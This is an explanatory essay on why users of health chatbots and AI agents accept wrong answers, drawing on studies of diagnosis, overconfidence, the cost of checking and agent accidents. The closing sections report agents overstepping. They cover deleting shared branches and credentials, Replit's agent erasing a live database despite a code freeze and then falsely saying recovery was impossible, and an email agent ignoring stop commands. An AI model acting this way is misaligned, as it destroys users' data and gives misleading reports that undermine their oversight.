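Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario included unnecessary details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

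Bean and colleagues recruited the participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios. In each, they had to choose a course of action and name all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

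On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

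The gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. Choosing a course of action had only one right answer, and the gap on that task was about 12 points, which was not statistically significant for Llama 3. The comparison between people with and without a chatbot avoids the scoring problem because both groups were scored the same way.

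Bean and colleagues found that people who used online searches or their own judgement were better at naming conditions than people who used a chatbot. The experiment found no such difference in choosing care, which matters more for a patient's safety, yet the researchers' summary says that people are better off without a chatbot. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned in a University of Oxford statement that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. These results suggest that using a search engine can be dangerous too, because most participants in every group chose the wrong course of action.

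### Where the right answer went missing

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, which shows where the right answer disappeared. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
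| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points from the test of the model alone to the conversation, and by at least another 34 points from the conversation to the user's final answer. Llama 3 did best alone, while Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, though the margins of error overlap. Picking the model with the highest test score would not necessarily have helped users.

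The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of a model and a scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information needed. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three facts can point to gallstones. Participants had a written description of the case, so they presumably left out symptoms because they didn't realise which ones the model needed. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer the reply towards one explanation.

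Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two people described the same student's headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset can be a sign of a bleed around the brain, so the difference in advice wasn't arbitrary, but a careful doctor would have asked the other person how the headache began.

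Other failures had less to do with what the user wrote. In two conversations, the model's reply focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two more, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Giving these models more context could therefore make the answer worse, though it is usually good advice. Another reply recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also gave the Australian emergency number.

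Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A user who accepted every suggestion would have accepted about twice as many wrong conditions as right ones, so dropping a correct suggestion isn't clear evidence of underreliance. To choose well, participants needed either medical knowledge or a way to check each suggestion. Two of them seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

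A few participants were more skilful. One seems to have deliberately withheld a fact and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, and steered the conversation to the right conclusion. Neither method requires a medical degree. However, 30 transcripts are too few to tell how common such skill is.

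Most users would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. People in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, even though their decisions were no better. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 802 American adults who used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own ratings. Tan and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign that the two ratings measure different things, but it also means that patients' satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

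### A question without its purpose

If the man with bromism never said that he meant to eat the bromide, he left out the most important fact. A chemist and a person on a self-designed diet could both ask what can replace chloride, but bromide is a sensible answer only for the chemist. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt, and presumes that a professional would have asked why the person wanted to know.

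In such a case, checking the answer may not reveal the danger, which comes from the mismatch between the answer and its use. If the man had looked up whether bromide can replace chloride in chemical compounds, he would have found that it can. He needed to ask whether bromide is safe to eat. His studies in nutrition may have made him confident enough to try the experiment without teaching him the toxicology that would have stopped him.

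A doctor would also have wanted to know about the rest of his diet. He distilled his own water and ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and the hospital found him deficient in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. These facts suggest that his experiments with food had already gone too far, but none of them would come up in a question about chemistry.

According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. That might help someone who describes a diet, but a question about replacing chloride gives the model little reason to suggest a doctor unless it first asks what the replacement is for.

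### Why simulated patients did better than real ones

Testing chatbots on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the scenarios, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right care in 57.3% of the 300 conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%.

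Simulated patients' scores did not show which scenarios real users would find hard. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 6 to 10 points higher at choosing care. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Part of the reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model and a scenario, they chose the right care either all ten times or never. Real people given the same scenario left out different facts and asked different questions, whereas ten runs of one model with the same instructions are close to ten visits by the same patient. GPT-4o's medical knowledge probably mattered too. Its instructions called for simple language and short messages but didn't require it to omit details that a worried 20-year-old might forget, so it may still have mentioned symptoms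 it recognised as important.

Models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

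### Who should supply the missing facts

The users left out parts of the case description they had been given, and they often dropped the right condition after the model suggested it. A user who had typed in the whole scenario would have come close to repeating the test that the models passed.

Bean and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the model. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and that a chatbot for patients will need similar skills. Much of ordinary diagnosis depends on the interview. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a classic 1975 study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. In 66 of 80 cases, it agreed with the diagnosis eventually accepted.

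*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a large randomised study, supports this view. It assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or extra turns. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against the diagnoses that some participants later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Because the assignment was random, more skilful users can't explain the difference. However, the researchers scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not what people decided to do, and better questions can help a model reach the right answer without helping the user recognise it.

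Users' knowledge also matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, found that those with access to a language model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison with the Oxford results, but the trial shows that people can make good use of a model's medical information. Medical students have learned over years of study to recognise important findings and judge whether a suggested disease fits the case. The general public can't be expected to have that training before using a chatbot. Lack of skill can also limit harmful uses of AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a trial with 153 novices, found that help from AI models did not significantly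 affect completion of a core set of laboratory tasks.

The case for blaming users is weakest where they left out a symptom. Someone who doesn't know that the speed of a headache's onset matters can't be expected to mention it, and a general instruction to "give more context" doesn't tell them which context to give. The model's training data almost certainly covers the point, so its developer is better placed to fix this. But only the user knows what the answer is for, and people could learn to state that, along with their age and any medicines they take, without studying medicine. Participants were only partly to blame for choosing badly among the model's suggestions, because two out of three conditions on the lists were wrong.

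### Limits of the experiment, and newer models

The participants received £2.25 each to imagine being ill, and a person in real pain might try harder or panic. A real patient can also answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. The scenarios dealt with common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare ones. These limits also applied to the control group, so they cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the finding that chatbots didn't help.

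A more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

The closest thing to a repeat is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan that aimed to recruit 6,360 participants in China. According to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, participants read one of 48 short cases, guessed the diagnosis and the urgency, and then tried again with either a search engine or one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because everyone guessed first, the researchers can separate what the tool added from what people already knew. The entry records the trial as completed in July 2025 but gives no results. The trial excluded anyone who finished in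 under six minutes with a model, or under three with the search engine, so it may have missed the hasty users who are most likely to make mistakes.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent four scripted cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many of the replies also included questions, but a tired or frightened reader might stop before reaching them. In one case, the patient reported throwing up and suspected food poisoning. None of the three models asked at that point about chronic illness or regular medicines. The patient later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin, a potentially life-threatening combination. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models began with warning signs and asked questions. A patient who plays down a symptom may therefore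 get less help with it.

Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, and the early home-care advice disappeared from all 12 replies. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The experiment can't show how often such failures happen, because it had only four cases and one run of each, but it shows that they still occur in models newer than those of 2024.

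Lay language itself seems to be a smaller obstacle. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on 17 medical scenarios and found that they did somewhat better with messages written in a patient's style than with exam-style prompts. But a physician had specified the cases and reviewed every message, whereas a real patient using the same plain words might leave out a crucial fact.

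*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations from four countries in the Global South. It found that ChatGPT's health answers did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded the models, and that GPT-5.2, the newest model it covered, did worse than its predecessor in India and Nigeria. This is discouraging, although the safety of an answer is different from the quality of the decision that follows.

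None of these studies measures whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed since 2024, but the Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how far better models alone could narrow it. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, and at most about half of those users can have kept it in their final answer. If a newer model named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations but users still kept it only half the time, about 48% of them would answer correctly, roughly the same as the people who used a search engine or their own knowledge in 2024. To do clearly better, users would also need help telling the right suggestion from the wrong ones.

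## Why users accept wrong answers without checking

The participants in the Oxford experiment had a hard job, because most of the models' suggestions were wrong and few people can judge a diagnosis. But people also accept wrong answers to puzzles they could work out with a pencil. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. An AI assistant gave correct answers to some problems and faulty answers to others. According to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. (The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80% acceptance for the same study.)

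Some participants would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, so 73% overstates the assistant's influence, but it did have some. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy dropped to about 31% when the advice was faulty, and that access to the assistant made people more confident even when it was wrong. Incentives didn't remove the effect. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed faulty advice more often, and that people who enjoy hard thinking or are good at unfamiliar problems followed it less. They call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", but the term doesn't explain why it happens.

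### Answers that look finished

A program that runs, or a report with headings and a chart, looks like work that somebody has already checked. For its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic searched 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 habits of skilled use. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced an artifact, such as a program, a document or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

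A polished result may discourage questions. Anthropic offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in many artifacts, such as a web page layout, than in a legal analysis. Users may also check results outside the chat, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague, and the logs would not record this. Such checks are quite likely for code. Separate figures for programs and documents would help test this explanation, because users cannot test a document, such as a tenancy agreement, by running it. If users questioned documents as little as they questioned programs, testing outside the chat would be a poor explanation.

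Running a program is not always a good check either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which inspecting data by eye worked and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. It also says that people who write code without being professional programmers have long adjusted code they don't fully understand until the output looks right. Output can look right even when the code is wrong, as when a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column and still shows a total.

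Anthropic also found that users who worked with Claude to refine its answers were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't. This is weaker evidence for the value of long conversations than it seems, because Anthropic recorded each habit as present or absent, and a longer conversation had more chances to show both. Conversations with artifacts also included more refinement but less questioning, so users can ask for many changes without looking for errors. The sample also left out single exchanges, in which a person takes the first answer without following up.

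Experiments give better evidence that appearance affects belief. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes work by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The length of an explanation is therefore a bad guide to whether the answer needs checking.

### A conversational tone

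*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested whether tone has a similar effect. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in a more or less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational replies found the false information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

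Liao and Sundar attribute the result to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Conversational replies made participants less likely to apply it. If that explains the result, people are using the wrong evidence, because a chatbot's apparent grasp of feelings has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer.

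Every reply in the experiment was false, which limits what the results can show about competence. A conversational tone might also make people more likely to believe true health advice, reducing underreliance while increasing overreliance. The participants also rated the credibility of an answer to someone else's question, and none of them had to decide on a treatment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) partly addresses the lack of true replies. Its participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. Tone may matter most to people who are unsure of the answer, since those who already know it need little persuading.

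### Misjudging oneself and the tool

People who think they got 17 out of 20 questions right have little reason to check their answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. Participants scored three to four points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study, but overestimated their scores by about as much. The second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

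| Group | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

People without AI overrated themselves just as much as people with it, as the last row of the table shows. This contradicts news reports that presented the ChatGPT users' overconfidence as evidence that AI inflates people's confidence. People without AI were also no better at sensing which of their answers were wrong. On average, a person was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong answers about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% of the time without it. Guessing would give 50%.

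Much of the misjudgement seems to be about what ChatGPT can do. After the first study, participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, about two more than people in the earlier study managed. Their estimate of the joint score was close to their estimate for ChatGPT alone. That makes sense for people who paste in a question and take the answer, which is roughly how 59% of participants described relying on it.

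Confidence in oneself and confidence in the tool can have opposite effects. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Koch also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities evaluated the output more actively. A lesson that lowered users' confidence in themselves but not in the tool might lead them to accept more wrong answers.

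People don't always overrate themselves. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a short test, and every group underestimated its score on average. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 of a question, and the group that used AI without any extra support underestimated by 0.53. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

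Fernandes and colleagues also found that participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly assessed their own performance less accurately. This is weak evidence against the hope that AI literacy will make users more careful, or that literacy does harm, because the correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies and so accounts for about 4% of the variation. People who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, and that alone could produce the correlation. Measuring literacy with a test would avoid this problem.

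### Is this a Dunning-Kruger effect?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst at a task overrate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues claim that the effect disappeared when people used AI. In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) reports that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. Some coverage of the Fernandes study, such as Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, goes further and suggests that AI reverses the effect.

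In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overrated itself by an average of 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. These averages don't support the claim that the effect disappeared. That claim comes from a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overrate oneself from the extra noise in weaker performers' judgements. Fernandes and colleagues found this noise in people without AI but no clear sign of it in people with ChatGPT.

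ChatGPT also narrowed the range of scores. When Fernandes and colleagues grouped participants by score, everyone in one of the two middle groups had scored 14 and everyone in the other had scored 15. If most people submit the model's answers, their scores depend largely on the model, and a "low performer" is no longer necessarily someone who is bad at logic. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they did, without removing the underlying effect.

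Researchers also dispute whether the Dunning-Kruger effect exists. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a review by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala of research that dismisses it as a statistical artefact. The typical study uses one test score both to sort people by skill and to measure their error. Bad luck on the test can therefore put a person in the bottom group and also widen the gap between their score and their estimate of it. Some of the classic pattern would appear even if skill had nothing to do with self-knowledge.

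Koch proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of the output, which AI can improve without improving their understanding, and rejects the idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch's explanation better describes someone who pastes in questions. Koch also writes that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment, but the comparison within the second study shows no widening.

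The four-point gap also depends on the model used at the time, GPT-4o, which got about a third of the problems wrong. Current models would probably solve nearly all of them. A user who pasted in the questions and guessed a score of 17 would then underestimate their score, even though they were no better at judging the answers.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking takes time, and many errors cost less than the time it would take to find them. A check is worth making when:

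chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes five minutes, which the user values at $2.50, and finds 80% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, the check is worth making only when an error would cost more than $62.50 ($2.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80)). The user should therefore check an answer about whether two drugs are safe together, but not a film recommendation.

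*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely more on AI when its output is harder to check. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists patchy internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference works as obstacles to checking in poorer regions. Models can also be less dependable there, because their training data has gaps. If the same check cost $7.50, a sensible user would do it only if the error would cost more than $187.50, so some of the people who encounter the most errors also have the most reason not to check.

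*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that chatbot users in general can check answers quickly compared with users of many other decision aids, by looking up a fact, generating a second reply or asking the system to explain its reasoning. Only the first of these is independent of the model, and a model that gets a fact wrong may repeat the error and explain it convincingly. *The Decision to Verify* describes participants who checked a chatbot's information by asking the same chatbot. Looking things up works best for single facts, and finding out what a diet plan has left out takes much longer.

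Users need a fair idea of the numbers in the formula to decide sensibly whether to check. Participants in the first logic study put ChatGPT's error rate at about 11%, when it was 32%. If a check costs $2.50 and finds 80% of errors, a person who believed the lower figure would check only when an error would cost more than about $28. At the true rate, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $10. Users can also misjudge the harm an error would do, as the man who replaced his table salt presumably did, or leave someone else to bear it, as when a lawyer saves an hour by not checking citations and puts the client at risk.

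Experience doesn't reliably correct users' estimates of an AI's accuracy. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They get accurate feedback on the AI only when they verify, and unchecked use gives them a noisier and more optimistic signal. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding, but it is realistic for errors that cause no immediate trouble. For example, if a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a user who checks the first 20 answers has a 36% chance of finding them all correct. The user might then reasonably stop checking and never learn that the tool is less accurate than it seemed.

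Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how often people accept errors that matter, because a paid volunteer loses little by getting a logic puzzle wrong. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, since faulty answers still lowered accuracy when Shaw and Nave offered incentives.

### What better models change

Current models make fewer errors, but they make them where users would not expect them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the five averaged 86%.

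Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The error rates are also higher than a typical user would see on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception. Still, the results show that when people test a tool before trusting it, a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct answer to nearly the same question later.

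Kelly and colleagues didn't study whether users notice such errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gets 10% of answers wrong and a better one 2%, but users accept 50% of the older model's errors and 90% of the better model's. The number of wrong answers users accept would still fall, from 50 to 18 in every 1,000 answers.

In this example, a loss of vigilance could not cancel the gain by itself. Even if users accepted every error, they would accept only 20 per 1,000 answers, compared with 50 before. The same holds whenever the new model's error rate is lower than the old rate of accepted errors.

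However, higher stakes could cancel the better model's advantage by making each accepted error more expensive. If an accepted error cost $100 on average with the older model, its 50 accepted errors per 1,000 answers cost $5,000 in total. The table shows the better model's total per 1,000 answers at different costs per error.

| Average cost of an accepted error, better model | Total per 1,000 answers | Change from the older model |
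|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,800 | 64% lower |
| $278 | about $5,000 | none |
| $500 | $9,000 | 80% higher |

The gain disappears once the average error does about 2.8 times as much harm (5 divided by 1.8). That could happen without any change in the model, because good results on small tasks give people a reason to try more serious ones. Someone who started with recipes might later ask about the dose of a blood thinner. More frequent use can also raise the total harm. A user who asked three times as many questions would accept 54 errors in the period in which they used to accept 50. In both cases the user may also gain more from the right answers, so greater total harm doesn't prove that they would be better off with the older model.

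The rise in acceptance isn't necessarily a failing either. When 10% of answers are wrong, the same $2.50 check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $31. When 2% are wrong, that threshold rises to about $156. At the lower error rate, a user is right to stop checking answers where an error would cost $50, but one who stops checking where it would cost $5,000 shows automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Researchers have long studied this problem in pilots and plant operators. Either kind of user could accept 90% of answers, so a study of complacency has to record the stakes as well as the acceptance rate.

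Users can also accept a larger share of wrong answers, even when they check as carefully as ever, if the remaining errors are harder to spot. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one, and suggests that errors on easy tasks are more surprising. A chatbot's miscount of coffee mugs is therefore a useful warning to its users. If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, users will see fewer such warnings, while a wrong tax calculation may still look just like a correct one.

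## What goes wrong when users hand actions to an agent

A user who accepts a wrong tax calculation can still notice the mistake before filing the return, but an agent might already have filed it. An agent is a language model plus a program that gives it tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next one, until it treats the job as finished. A four-word request can lead to dozens of commands, and the model has to fill in every detail the user left out.

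### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project that let programmers work on changes without disturbing the main version. Some exist only on one programmer's computer, and others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to select which ones to remove, and deleted them. Anthropic thinks the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't say how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone recovered them.

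A request to clean up old branches leaves open which copies the user means and what counts as old. A branch that nobody has touched for six months may be abandoned, or it may hold work that somebody plans to finish. A chatbot given the same request would list commands for the user to read before running any of them.

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy.

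*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how the wording of a request affects whether an agent oversteps. In each of its 500 scenarios, the agent could complete a harmless request safely but also had opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that was the only copy of some important credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials. On matched scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

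The scenarios contain deliberate traps, so 17.1% isn't the rate in ordinary use. The comparison does suggest that users can prevent some accidents by stating limits. But they can state only the limits they think of, and someone who doesn't know that a folder contains credentials won't tell the agent to leave those credentials alone.

The rate of overstepping also depended on the product running the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs across the models tested, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products.

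People also disagree about what a request permits. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether the instructions for office tasks authorised 106 proposed actions, and they reached no clear majority on 28. They were better at recognising when a task needed clarification, agreeing that 10 of the 13 tasks designed to be ambiguous did and that 40 of the 48 others did not. It may therefore be more realistic to expect an agent to ask before an irreversible step than to always infer the right limits.

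### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and according to SaaStr he had given the agent 11 warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the app. He later recovered the data himself.

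Several reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such a confession after any accident, so the confession is poor evidence of the cause. A better explanation is that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so an agent doing test work could destroy real records. Lemkin had never suspected this, and in its account SaaStr asks whether that was its own fault. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Within days, the company began separating test and live data into different databases.

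The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. It also noted that Lemkin never published his exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how clear his instructions were.

Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about AI, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged the claim about recovery, which seems about right. Replit was responsible for giving the agent access to live data and for having no way to enforce a freeze. By Lemkin's account, the model acted against a plain instruction and then gave him false information. Lemkin's own mistakes were keeping data he cared about in an experimental project and trusting the agent's answer about recovery without checking it. More skill would have shortened the crisis but probably wouldn't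 have prevented the deletion, unless it had led him to choose another tool.

An instruction to ask first can also fail, even when the user is an expert in AI. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to seek approval. She reported that the instruction disappeared when the software condensed a long session to save space. The agent then tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it.

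### A database lost through delegation

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, had more control over his accident in February 2026, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases and records everything it manages in a "state file". The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

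Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and started to build it again. He stopped the process when he noticed the long list of new resources, but it had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to find and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the state file from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates.

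That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake alone produced only duplicates, and the deletion also required the agent to swap the state files and Grigorev to let it run a destructive command. He blames himself for delegating steps he should have reviewed and for never fully testing his backups. This slightly understates the agent's part, since he had asked it to delete only the duplicates. The cloud service allowed one request to remove both the database and its backups, but it also offered deletion protection, which he turned on only afterwards. He probably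 still bears the largest share of the responsibility.

Grigorev had domain expertise. He teaches Terraform, and in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he says this makes the story embarrassing. He didn't know that the agent had swapped the files, but Terraform can list everything a command will destroy, and he would almost certainly have recognised his own database on that list. The case is therefore partly naive use and partly carelessness. He now reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself.

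### Why people approve almost everything

Approval prompts are supposed to catch such commands. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic says people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, which it calls approval fatigue. Browser warnings have the same problem.

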